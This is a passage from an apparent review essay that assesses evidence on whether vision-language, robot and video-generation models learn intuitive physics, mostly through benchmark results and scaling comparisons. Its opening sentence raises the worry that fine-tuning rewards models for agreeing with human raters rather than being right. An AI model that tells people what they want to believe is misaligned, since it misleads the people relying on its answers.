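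One worry about the reply is that fine-tuning may select for agreeing with human raters as much as for being right, because raters reward answers they believe. The reply's conditions may also be too easy to meet. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026), agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

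*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the most important objection for physical reasoning, asking why reference matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about the world, whether or not they are accurate. A state can have the function of tracking barriers but track them badly, so a video language model could refer to barriers and still score 50% on GRASP. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that reference needs a body, but a model might still have to act to learn physics.

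### Learning by building towers

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this with simulated blocks. They used the version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters and showed it pictures of towers of two to four coloured cubes. In one set of pictures the top cube was off-centre, and in the other a cube lay on the floor beside the tower. There were four tasks:

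- **Judge:** say whether a tower with an off-centre top cube is stable.
- **Centre top:** give a number that moves the top cube sideways to the most stable position.
- **Centre floor:** give a number that moves the floor cube sideways to the centre.
- **Stack:** give two numbers that move the floor cube sideways and up onto the tower.

For each task, the researchers trained separate copies of the model, some through interaction and others on examples of correct answers. The copies that learned through interaction tried 16 answers for each picture and received a reward for each answer. In the building tasks, the reward depended on where the cube ended up and whether the tower was stable. All the copies trained for 10,000 steps, and the researchers then tested each one on every task.

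The table gives average rewards, with interaction first and examples second. A perfect score is 1 for judging and 20 for the other tasks, and bad or unreadable answers can push the average below zero.

| Tested on | Trained on judge | Trained on centre top | Trained on centre floor | Trained on stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
| Centre top | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 0.8 / −0.2 |
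| Centre floor | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 19.3 |
| Stack | −0.7 / −0.8 | −0.5 / −0.6 | 3.7 / −5.0 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Both methods worked well on the task the model had practised, but neither led to reliable transfer. Copies that could centre the top cube almost perfectly scored about zero when the cube was on the floor, although the only real difference was how far it had to move. Going from stacking to centring the floor cube should have been easy, since it requires only one of the two numbers that stacking requires. The copy trained on examples managed it, but the copy trained by interaction often kept giving two numbers and scored 12.8 when the researchers counted only answers in the right form.

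In one case interaction may have helped. Judging stability depends on how far the top cube is off-centre, which the "centre top" copies had learned to correct. The copy trained on examples scored 0.62 at judging. The copy trained by interaction scored 0.79 according to the paper's table of results, but 0.62 according to its text. If 0.79 is right, interaction had a clear advantage on the kind of transfer the researchers had predicted. That advantage didn't extend to 100 photographs of real wooden towers, where the two copies were right 57% and 53% of the time. Every trained copy did worse than people on the photographs.

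When the researchers trained a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, by interaction to centre the top cube, what it learned didn't transfer meaningfully to any other task either. Training it on examples instead led to some transfer to judging stability. Training an older 7-billion-parameter model for up to 48,000 steps made it overfit to the particular reward.

Practising on the top cube did help that older model learn to judge stability, as it needed fewer examples than a copy that hadn't practised. It also kept both skills when it learned two tasks in turn by interaction, whereas learning from examples made it worse at the first task.

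But this interaction was much more limited than what Bisk and colleagues had in mind. The model wrote a number and received a score, and never saw the tower fall. The researchers also tried a version that showed the model two earlier moves and their results before it made its own. The model learned this version too, but the skill didn't transfer between it and the single-picture version in either direction. They also trained only small modules added to the model. The study is good evidence that trial and error with a reward isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from handling many different objects over a long time.

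### Choosing the right experiment

Someone who learns by acting also has to decide what to try. In *New Evidence, Same Choice*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this for sliding blocks, bouncing objects and masses on springs. In each problem, the model sees one measurement and must answer a question about a new trial. It can answer at once or choose another measurement, and it should choose the one that uses the fewest resources while still settling the question.

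For the block, the sliding distance is

d = J² / (2μgm²)

where J is the strength of the push, μ is friction, g is gravity and m is mass. Suppose the push is 2 newton-seconds, g is roughly 10, and the mass is either 1 or 2 kilograms. If the first measurement shows that friction is 0.2, the block will slide either 1 metre or 0.25 metres. To say whether it will pass a mark at 0.4 metres, the model has to measure the mass. If friction is 0.1, the distances are 2 metres and 0.5 metres. The block passes the mark either way, so measuring the mass would be a waste.

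Saha and colleagues built 288 pairs like this, in which only the picture of the first measurement changes, and the right choice changes with it. They tested six open models with 2.2 to 32 billion parameters, without extra training. When the models answered directly, they made the same choice for both pictures in at least 95% of pairs, and none got both choices right in more than 0.3%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL got about half of the individual decisions right, the same as a model that always answered at once would.

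Letting the models write a sentence or two of reasoning helped a little. The best model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, made both choices correctly in 5.9% of pairs. Picking at random from the five options would get both right about 4% of the time. That is within the 95% interval around the model's score (3.1% to 9.0%), so even the best model may have been no better than chance.

The models failed in different ways. When more evidence was needed and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen chose to measure a single property, 83.5% of the time it chose the one it had already seen measured. The 32-billion-parameter version rarely did that, but it stopped too early on 75.7% of the questions that needed another test.

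These results fit the view that passive training doesn't teach a model to experiment, but a simpler explanation is that the models were also bad at the physics. When Saha and colleagues supplied both properties as numbers, so the models only had to calculate the answer, the best score was 50.4%. They had planned to require 75% from one of the models before treating its choices as a separate skill. They also warn that three sizes of Qwen don't establish a trend with size, and none of the six models is among the strongest of 2026.

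### Looking as a kind of action

People also act when they look, moving their eyes to check a guess and then looking somewhere else. A multimodal model usually encodes a picture once, although it can shift its attention among the encoded patches as it reasons. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed 17 tasks that are hard to do in one glance, such as counting separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph or following a tangled rope from end to end.

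GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models working without tools, but it got only 10.6% of 85 items correct and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Giving the models more time to reason barely narrowed the gap with people, so the weakness is real even in models that do extremely well at mathematics and code.

This is a weakness in looking rather than in physical reasoning, since none of the tasks requires predicting what an object will do. It could still affect physical reasoning, because a model that loses track of a rope may also lose track of a ball among other balls. Coding agents, which could write and run programs to inspect the pictures, scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Acting on the picture evidently helps, even when the underlying model is no larger. But the gains came mostly on tasks that code could solve reliably, and the agents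 often failed to detect when their code had misread a picture.

### What robots show

Robots should provide the best evidence for the action view. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière now consider these models the most interesting case for the question of reference, because training selects some of their internal states for helping the robot succeed. The models' scores on standard manipulation tasks have risen quickly.

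Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue in *Position* that these scores can't show physical reasoning. Suppose a robot picks up a cup when asked. It may have worked out how to handle a cup of that weight, or it may have recognised the cup and repeated a movement that worked on similar ones in training. The success rate is the same either way. Even an object missing from the robot's own training data may have appeared many times in the web images used to train its vision-language model.

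Chen and colleagues count an ability as physical only if the robot adjusts when the physical conditions change while the meaning of the task stays the same. An empty cup and a full one can look alike and come with the same instruction, but they need different handling. A robot that lifts both without spilling needs more than the ability to recognise cups. Standard benchmarks don't vary conditions in this controlled way.

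They go further and claim that a vision-language model trained on still images and text can't represent properties such as mass and friction, however large it is. This seems too strong. A model can't tell from a picture whether a closed box is full, but neither can a person. When weight is related to appearance, as it is for bricks and sponges, a model can learn the connection from text. Robot models also learn from recordings of robots at work, which show what happened after each movement.

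The same problem affects claims about model size. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper on GR00T N1, a 2025 robot model, suggests that a stronger vision-language model helps a robot adapt to physical tasks. That may well be true, but a larger model could also raise the success rate just by recognising more objects and following more instructions. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to train the same robot model at several sizes and test each one on objects that look identical but differ in weight or friction.

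## Does accuracy rise with size within a model family?

Few researchers can afford to train the same multimodal model at several sizes to isolate the effect of size. The closest substitute is to compare the versions a developer has released under one name, such as Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. These versions usually come from the same team in the same year, with similar data and training methods. Differences in their scores therefore have fewer possible explanations than the gap between GPT-4 and Video-LLaMA, which led Jassim and colleagues to suggest that size might be enough.

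Models within a family can also differ in ways other than size. The largest version may have a wider vision encoder, as in InternVL 2.5, or use only some of its parameters at a time, as in Qwen3.5. Developers may train the versions on different amounts of data. They also release only one finished model per size, so outsiders can't tell how much a score would change if the developers repeated the training.

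The kind of language model inside a multimodal model can matter more than its size. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models on 10,002 multiple-choice questions about physical properties, spatial relations, scenes and events. The models included four versions of InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model. Two use the language model T5 and scored 36.2% with 4 billion parameters and 38.5% with 12 billion. The other two use Vicuna and scored 23.8% with 7 billion and 29.9% with 13 billion. The larger version did better in each pair, but the smallest of the four beat the largest by about six points.

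### Scores at the smallest and largest sizes

Three other studies include model families at several sizes. Ballout and colleagues tested three families on GRASP's intuitive-physics clips. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Vision*, used videos of moving liquids and asked models either to choose the next frame or to say whether a sequence contained a wrong one. Peng and colleagues included the Qwen models in PhysVista. The PhysVista scores below are for its questions on physical reasoning. The PhysBench scores for the two InternVL families come from the longer version of *PhysBench* (2025).

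All scores are in per cent, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Family | Sizes | Task | Guessing | Smallest | Largest | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B–72B | GRASP | 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B–72B | GRASP | 50 | about 50 | 53–54 | 80 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 2B–78B | GRASP | 50 | about 50 | 53–54 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B–13B | PhysBench | 25 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 95.9 |
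| VILA-1.5 | 3B–13B | PhysBench | 25 | 34.1 | 37.2 | 95.9 |
| PLLaVA | 7B–13B | PhysBench | 25 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 95.9 |
| InternVL2 | 1B–40B | PhysBench | 25 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 95.9 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 1B–38B | PhysBench | 25 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3B–72B | Next frame | 25 | 24.4 | 28.1 | – |
| InternVL 2.5 | 2B–26B | Next frame | 25 | 25.3 | 20.6 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | 3B–72B | Wrong frame | 50 | 51.9 | 52.1 | – |
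| Qwen3-VL | 8B–32B | PhysVista | – | 46.7 | 55.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B–397B | PhysVista | – | 53.6 | 57.8 | – |

The largest model beat the smallest in 10 of the 13 rows, but by more than five points in only three. This is decent evidence for the most modest version of the hypothesis, that scores tend to rise with size. There is much less evidence that an ability appears at some size. In the studies that also tested people, even the best model scored more than 25 points below them.

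### The direct test of GRASP's suggestion

Jassim and Bruni, two of the three researchers behind the GRASP rows, had helped create GRASP, and the team set out to test the suggestion about size. They had reason to expect progress because, on a leaderboard that combines many vision-language tests, the largest Qwen2.5-VL scored nearly 50 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter PandaGPT, one of the models in the original study.

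Ballout and colleagues asked each model the yes-or-no question in three ways. They let it answer freely, compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", or compared those probabilities after having it describe the video. Most of the nine open models scored at chance or below. The largest Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5 models did best, but neither reached 54%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model of undisclosed size, scored 53.7%.

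Gemini's score of 53.7% is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 4,096 clips are independent, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,096), or about 0.78 percentage points, so Gemini's 3.7-point lead over chance is nearly five standard errors. The effect is still small, at about 150 more correct answers than the 2,048 expected from guessing. A model that always got 7.4% of the clips right and guessed on the rest would do as well. The same calculation gives about 60% for people.

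The clips aren't independent, though, because they are variations on 16 scenes. In one, an object that has lost its support either lands on the ground or hangs in mid-air. The largest InternVL 2.5 judged 97.7% of that scene's clips correctly when it described the video first. If it had scored 50%, the chance rate, on each of the other 15 scenes, its overall score would be (97.7 + 15 × 50) / 16, or 53.0%. Success in a single scene could therefore account for nearly all of its lead over chance.

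An accuracy of 97.7% seems to reflect a real but narrow ability. An object hanging in mid-air is visible in a single frame, so a model may not have to follow anything over time. The much smaller V-JEPA also did best on support. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.9% on another scene involving gravity, so good results weren't limited to large models.

Poor vision, a possible reason the original models failed on physics, is now a weaker explanation for at least one model. Scored by comparing answer probabilities, the largest Qwen2.5-VL averaged 99.7% on colour, shape, movement and direction. It identified which way a ball was rolling 99.4% of the time, but did little better than chance at judging whether the ball's behaviour was possible.

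Even this result depended on how the question was asked. When the same model answered freely, it named the direction correctly only 52.5% of the time. The largest InternVL 2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision models scored below 50% on direction with every method, where guessing would score 25%, so poor vision could still be limiting them. Seeing which way a ball rolls is also easier than noticing that it has ended up on the wrong side of a hidden barrier. When the researchers asked the three largest models to describe a ball rolling up a ramp without slowing down, all three missed important details or described things that weren't there.

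On IntPhys 2, the largest models reached at most 52% accuracy, and InternVL 2.5 did slightly worse with 78 billion parameters than with 8 billion. The researchers concluded that the gains were too small to suggest that size alone would solve the task.

This conclusion is fair for models of up to 78 billion parameters, less than half the size of GPT-3. Accuracy might still jump at a larger size, but nothing in these results suggests that such a jump is near.

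### Broader questions about the physical world

Chow and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with PhysBench, writing that physical understanding "does not scale with model size". Their main evidence came from LLaVA-1.5, VILA-1.5 and PLLaVA, none of which has more than 13 billion parameters. For example, they noted that VILA-1.5 fell from 34.1% to 32.9% between its two smaller sizes while improving on ordinary visual questions. Their example leaves out the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 37.2%.

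Results for the newer families in *PhysBench* contradict the general claim. InternVL2 gained 13 points between 1 billion and 40 billion parameters, and InternVL 2.5 gained nearly 16 between 1 billion and 38 billion. These are the largest gains with size in the table. The vision encoder may account for some of them, since it also grows in InternVL 2.5.

InternVL 2.5 gained about three points of accuracy for each doubling in size. At that rate, it would need 14 or 15 more doublings to match people, which would take it to nearly a quadrillion parameters. This estimate is very rough because it extends a straight line through only two data points. At any size that is practical now, much of the improvement would have to come from better data or training.

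It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from better reasoning about the pictures and videos. Peng and colleagues criticise PhysBench because its wording lets models answer some questions without watching the video. A larger language model may be better at guessing from the wording. GRASP is less vulnerable to such guessing because the question stays the same while the video changes, which may be one reason size helps much less there.

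Chow and colleagues suspect that the training data is the main problem. They counted words in the training data of three of the models and found that words common in PhysBench, such as "direction", were rare. PLLaVA's data mentioned collisions but mostly described them without explaining what caused them. This fits with what Kamath and colleagues argue, that captions leave out much of what a model would need to learn.

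Experts also examined the mistakes that three models made on 500 of the questions. They attributed 37% of GPT-4o's errors to perception, 34% to missing knowledge and 14% to reasoning. A larger model might well reason better, but these figures suggest that faulty reasoning caused only a small share of GPT-4o's mistakes. The models performed better when the researchers gave them similar worked examples, either in the prompt or through further training.

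### Following a moving liquid

PhysBench mixes many skills, so Li, Wang and colleagues tried to isolate a more basic one. They showed models five frames from a video of a liquid in motion, such as someone pouring honey. One task was to pick the next frame from four candidates, and the other was to say whether the sequence was intact or contained a frame from elsewhere in the video. A person could solve the second task by noticing that one frame looks out of place, so it tests whether a model can follow change more than whether it understands physics.

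On the next-frame task, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 24.4% at its smallest size to 26.8% at 7 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion. If the roughly 4,000 questions are split evenly among the four combinations of task and frame spacing, the 3.7-point gain is about two standard errors, so it could be partly noise. On the wrong-frame task, its accuracy stayed between 51.9% and 53.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter version did best.

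InternVL 2.5's accuracy at choosing the next frame fell from 25.3% at 2 billion parameters to 20.6% at 26 billion, according to the paper's text. The paper's table gives 20.2% for the larger model, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the result because both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing. On the wrong-frame task, however, the 26-billion-parameter version scored 55.1%, the best in its family. Whether size appears to help this family therefore depends on the task.

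Turning on a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had a much larger effect. GLM-4.1V, an open model with 9 billion parameters, rose from 54.0% to 79.1% on the wrong-frame task, which put it ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 25.4% to 37.2% on the next-frame task. The number of parameters didn't change, so the 25-point gain on the wrong-frame task can't be due to size.

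This is less decisive than it looks, because GLM-4.1V's developers trained it to reason in this way, so switching the mode off may put it at an unusual disadvantage. The benefit also varied a lot, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.1 points on the wrong-frame task from its own reasoning mode.

Further training made a large difference too. The researchers simulated liquids and made pictures that showed faster-moving parts in a stronger blue. They trained models to match these pictures to ordinary videos and to use them when choosing the next frame. Qwen2-VL gained 14.4 points on the next-frame task and GLM-4.1V gained 20.7. Some of the improvement carried over to cloth and smoke, which were not in the training. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the liquid tasks raised Qwen2-VL's score on cloth only from 22.4% to 23.6%.

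For this skill, changes in training and in how a model answers improved accuracy several times more than increasing Qwen2-VL's size more than twentyfold. That is good evidence against treating size as the main remedy. It doesn't show that size is useless, because the study didn't test a small and a large model with the same extra training.

### Has the amount changed?

Comparisons within one family rest on only a few models. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled 112 models from many families to see how closely scores on a classic child psychology test follow model size.

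In one test video, someone pours all the liquid from one glass into another of a different shape, which changes the level but not the amount. In a matching control video, the person leaves much of the liquid behind, so the second glass holds less than the first did. Other pairs involve spreading out a row of coins, moving a straw or reshaping a lump of playdough. The model must classify the quantity as the same, larger or smaller, so guessing would score 33.3%. Six people who answered a sample of the questions got 98.35% right.

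The controls expose models that answer "the same" regardless of the video, as many tended to do. Across the 112 models, those that did better on the conservation videos tended to do worse on the controls (a correlation of −0.51). When the researchers replaced the frames with blank white images, models answered "the same" to 85.7% of the questions for which that was correct, compared with only about 60% when they saw the real frames. Most of their apparent success at conservation evidently didn't depend on seeing the video.

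Luo and colleagues also counted how often each model judged both videos in a pair correctly. Of the 112 models, 82 did so less than 10% of the time. Guessing would get both videos right 11.1% of the time (⅓ × ⅓), not 33.3%, the figure the researchers treat as chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all proprietary, exceeded 33.3%. These three models were therefore well above chance, though far below people.

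The researchers then compared scores with size for models from 1 billion to 76 billion parameters. Size explained 1.9% of the variance in scores on conserving videos, so it hardly helps to predict a model's score. On the controls, size explained 23.9% of the variance, and larger models tended to do better.

Luo and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more inclined to say that an amount has changed, but don't reason any better. This seems a little too pessimistic. If larger models were only saying "changed" more often, their accuracy on the conserving videos should have fallen, but it showed almost no trend with size. Doing better on one kind of video without doing worse on the other is a modest improvement.

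The fit can't show that size caused the higher accuracy. The pooled models also differ in developer, data and design, so a large model may do better because a stronger team built it. More than three-quarters of the variance on the controls isn't explained by size. The researchers tried other remedies, but none worked reliably. More frames didn't help, and asking for step-by-step descriptions lowered scores on coins and straws, whereas reasoning raised scores on the liquid tasks.

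### Abilities that develop early and late

A larger study by much of the same team suggests that the benefit of size depends on the kind of ability. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models, including 205 open ones with 1 billion to 110 billion parameters. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities. The researchers arranged these by the stage at which children develop them, following the psychologist Jean Piaget:

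| Stage | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Earliest | Telling where one object ends and another begins (boundary); seeing an object as one continuous thing over time (continuity); knowing that hidden objects still exist (permanence); understanding space (spatiality); knowing that a change in appearance needn't be a change in the object (perceptual constancy) |
| Middle | Intuitive physics; taking another person's viewpoint; conservation; sorting things into categories within categories |
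| Latest | Working out what others want (intentionality); mechanical reasoning; tool use |

People did well at every stage. The models did much worse on the earliest abilities than on the later ones, where they sometimes matched or beat people. Adding parameters also helped less with the early abilities, and in some cases it didn't help at all.

Permanence and continuity, two of the principles GRASP tests, are in the group that gained least. This could explain why larger models improve on broad benchmarks such as PhysBench but barely improve on GRASP. A larger language model has more chances to use what it learned from text when a test includes questions about tools and mechanisms than when the question is whether a ball still exists behind a screen.

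The researchers also tested whether larger models understood the questions they got right. They edited pictures to change the feature that determines the answer, so that a model relying on familiar patterns would now be wrong. A model with the relevant knowledge should answer both versions correctly. Larger models did not get steadily better at this, and tended to rely on shortcuts instead. As with the conservation controls, testing only the familiar version would have made size look more helpful than it was.

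These conclusions depend partly on how the researchers classified the abilities. For example, they put intuitive physics in the middle group, separate from permanence and continuity, which most of the other studies count as part of intuitive physics. The questions about early abilities may also be harder for models for reasons unrelated to child development, such as the need to track small objects through several frames.

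### The case for size as the main factor

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) disagree with this general picture in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*. They tested 11 models on CausalPhys, a benchmark of 3,062 questions about what a scene contains, what will happen next, what an action would change and how to reach a goal. They call model capacity the "primary determinant of success" because a small Qwen model did worse than two larger ones.

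The Qwen models scored 35.1% with 3 billion parameters, 50.7% with 7 billion and 52.7% with 32 billion. But they belong to three different generations, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, so this is not a comparison within one family. The full set of open models supports the claim even less:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 35.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 5.6B | 52.0 |
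| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 50.7 |
| Llama | 11B | 34.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 24B | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32B | 52.7 |
| InternVL3 | 78B | 59.2 |

The largest model came first, slightly ahead of GPT-4o. But Phi-4-Multimodal almost matched a model nearly six times its size and beat Llama, which has twice as many parameters, by more than 17 points. The rank correlation between size and accuracy is about 0.57, but with only seven models, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in ten.

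Tang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on explanations of how the objects and events in a scene affect each other. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 53.5% to 70.7% with no increase in size. Training it on the answers alone raised accuracy almost as much, to 67.6%. But the model's own explanations then mentioned only 9% of the relevant causal relations, down from 21%, so this gain probably came from learning patterns in the questions. The model seems to have learned something more general when trained on explanations, since it also gained four points on PhysBench without training on that benchmark.

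*Interpretable Physics Reasoning and Performance Taxonomy in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is another exception, reporting a strong positive correlation between parameter count and a combined score for accuracy and reasoning quality. Its top-ranked model was a Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, so the correlation probably reflects differences among small models. Size quite possibly matters a lot for models in that range and less for larger ones.

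### Gains from size and gains from a new generation

PhysVista, from October 2026, allows a comparison between making a model larger and replacing it with a newer one. Its reasoning score combines five tasks, such as putting four shuffled frames in order, explaining an event and predicting what happens next. Peng and colleagues print averages of 67.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Sol, the two newest models, but these include a sixth task, on violations of physical principles, that the other models' averages leave out. On the same five tasks, the two models score 73.1% and 68.5%, so the printed averages understate their progress.

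These are the scores before and after each change, in per cent:

| Change | All five tasks | Ordering frames | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger: Qwen3.5, 27B to 397B | 53.6 → 57.8 | 62.7 → 68.0 | 30.4 → 36.3 |
| Larger: Qwen3-VL, 8B to 32B | 46.7 → 55.6 | 57.3 → 70.0 | 28.9 → 45.9 |
| Newer: Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 57.6 → 73.1 | 52.0 → 90.7 | 48.2 → 58.5 |
| Newer: GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Sol | 49.9 → 68.5 | 41.3 → 82.7 | 48.2 → 46.7 |
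| Newer: Qwen3-VL 32B to Qwen3.5 27B | 55.6 → 53.6 | 70.0 → 62.7 | 45.9 → 30.4 |

The new Claude and GPT models gained much more than either Qwen family gained from size. Qwen3.5's gain was 29 more correct answers out of 696, about one and a half standard errors. GPT-6 Sol answered 130 more questions correctly than GPT-5.2, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

But about half of the improvement in both Claude and GPT came from the task of ordering frames. Two older models, Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, had already scored at least 90% on that task. On prediction, which is closer to intuitive physics, GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.2. The largest gain on prediction came from increasing Qwen3-VL from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, which raised its score by 17 points.

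That result gives some support to the idea that size alone improves accuracy, since both Qwen3-VL models use all their parameters for every token. But it rests on only 135 questions, and the pattern didn't hold for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters but scored only 36.3% on prediction, well below the older 32-billion-parameter model. Size also didn't help Qwen3-VL on questions about what would have happened under different conditions, where the smaller model scored 26.9% and the larger one 26.1%.

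In the last row of the table, the newer Qwen model did slightly worse overall than the older one of roughly the same size, so "newer" cannot be treated as a cause of improvement either. A new generation brings changes to data, training, design and often size, and whether it improves physical reasoning depends on what those changes are.

Outsiders don't know what changed between versions of Claude and GPT, or even whether the newer models are larger. If GPT-6 Sol is much larger than GPT-5.2, size may account for some of the gain attributed to the new generation. If it is no larger, the improvement must have come from better training or longer reasoning. Even if the companies published parameter counts, we couldn't tell how much size contributed, because they probably changed other things at the same time.

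## Do larger video generators learn physical laws?

Making a vision-language model larger mostly enlarges the part that learned from text. Video generators learn mainly from moving images, so they better test the effect of size when the training data show physical events directly. A generator must also show a specific outcome. For example, to continue a clip of a ball rolling towards a barrier, it must draw what the ball does next.

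Many current video generators use diffusion. A compression network turns each training video into a shorter numerical code, and the generator learns to remove random noise that developers add to the code. To make a new video, the generator starts with noise and removes it in steps, guided by a starting picture, a written prompt or both. The compression network then turns the finished code back into frames. A generator has to produce complete frames, whereas V-JEPA can leave unpredictable detail out of its representation.

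### The optimists' case

OpenAI made the best-known claim for video generators in its 2024 technical report on Sora, where it described them as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world" (quoted in Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*). Supporters argue, much as Sutskever does about text, that a model can't predict the next frame unless it has learned how objects move and that they fall. Sceptics reply that a generator could make realistic videos just by reproducing common patterns.

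The most detailed case for optimism comes from Google DeepMind. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave the company's Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, without training it for the task. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the videos themselves. These are some of the success rates on tasks involving physics:

| Task | Success (%) |
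|---|---|
| Roll a mirrored sphere through a room, with correct reflections | 100 |
| Roll a glass sphere through a room, with the view through it inverted | 92 |
| Let go of a rock in water | 83 |
| Drape a silk scarf over a vase | 67 |
| Let go of a bottle cap in water | 58 |
| Drop objects on earth | 50 |
| Drop objects on the moon | 50 |
| Turn on a burner under a material | 25 |

Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. This standard is generous when only a few outcomes are possible. A generator that chose at random whether each object floats or sinks would get both the rock and the cap right a quarter of the time. Veo 3's rates imply about 49% (0.83 × 0.58), which is better than guessing, but the model could reach that rate by having learned that rocks sink.

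When instructed to get a walnut out of an aquarium, Veo 3 showed someone using a tool in 92% of the videos, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only 8% of them. Passing through the glass violates solidity, the same principle tested with the ball and barrier. In other videos, a golf ball went through a vase neck that was too narrow for it, and two colliding objects paused on impact before an invisible force pushed them together.

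The text prompts may also explain some of the successes. The prompt for the falling objects said that they "fall due to gravity". *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the general problem that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt said it would. Google's system also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before the generator receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model couldn't reliably solve their mazes and symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, but they don't report the same check for the physics tasks.

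They compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, on seven other tasks. Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes and Veo 2 solved 14%. Veo 3 also lined up the right number of animals from a picture within ten attempts 93% of the time, though choosing the number at random would succeed 69% of the time. The gain on mazes is large, but none of the seven tasks tested physics. Google hasn't disclosed the size of either model, so the gain can't be attributed to size.

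### Familiar speeds, new combinations and unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained small video generators of one design, in several sizes, on the same simulated videos of coloured two-dimensional shapes. They trained each model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.

In the simplest scenes, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball flew through the air and fell. The models had 22.5 million, 89.5 million or 310 million parameters, and the training sets had 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the ball's speed in the generated frames and compared it with the true speed.

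Scaling up the model and its training data worked very well for speeds and sizes within the training range. For a ball moving at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most. The same measurement on the real videos gave an error of 0.010, so there was almost no room for further improvement.

Outside the range, the same 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the range. Larger models and more data didn't reliably help, even though the only law to learn here was that the ball keeps moving at the same speed. The middle-sized model's error was 0.433 at first, 0.328 with ten times as much data, and 0.358 with a hundred times as much. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

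New combinations of familiar objects gave a more encouraging result. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, that fall and hit each other. Every scene contained four of the eight, which makes 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong:

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Wrong-looking videos, new combinations (%) |
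|---|---|---|
| 456M | 6 | 67 |
| 456M | 30 | 18 |
| 456M | 60 | 10 |
| 89.5M | 60 | 24 |

With 60 combinations in training, a model five times larger made fewer than half as many videos that looked wrong. This is some of the best evidence that size by itself can improve physical prediction. But size didn't replace varied data. When trained on only six combinations, the larger model still failed two thirds of the time, even though those six included every pairing of the eight objects.

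Kang and colleagues then examined how the models failed. They trained one on videos of slow and fast balls, leaving out the speeds in between. Given a ball at a middle speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training videos. When the researchers narrowed the range of missing speeds, the model handled most of them correctly. They trained another model only on fast balls, including some mirror-image videos in which the balls moved in the opposite direction. When given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it turn around.

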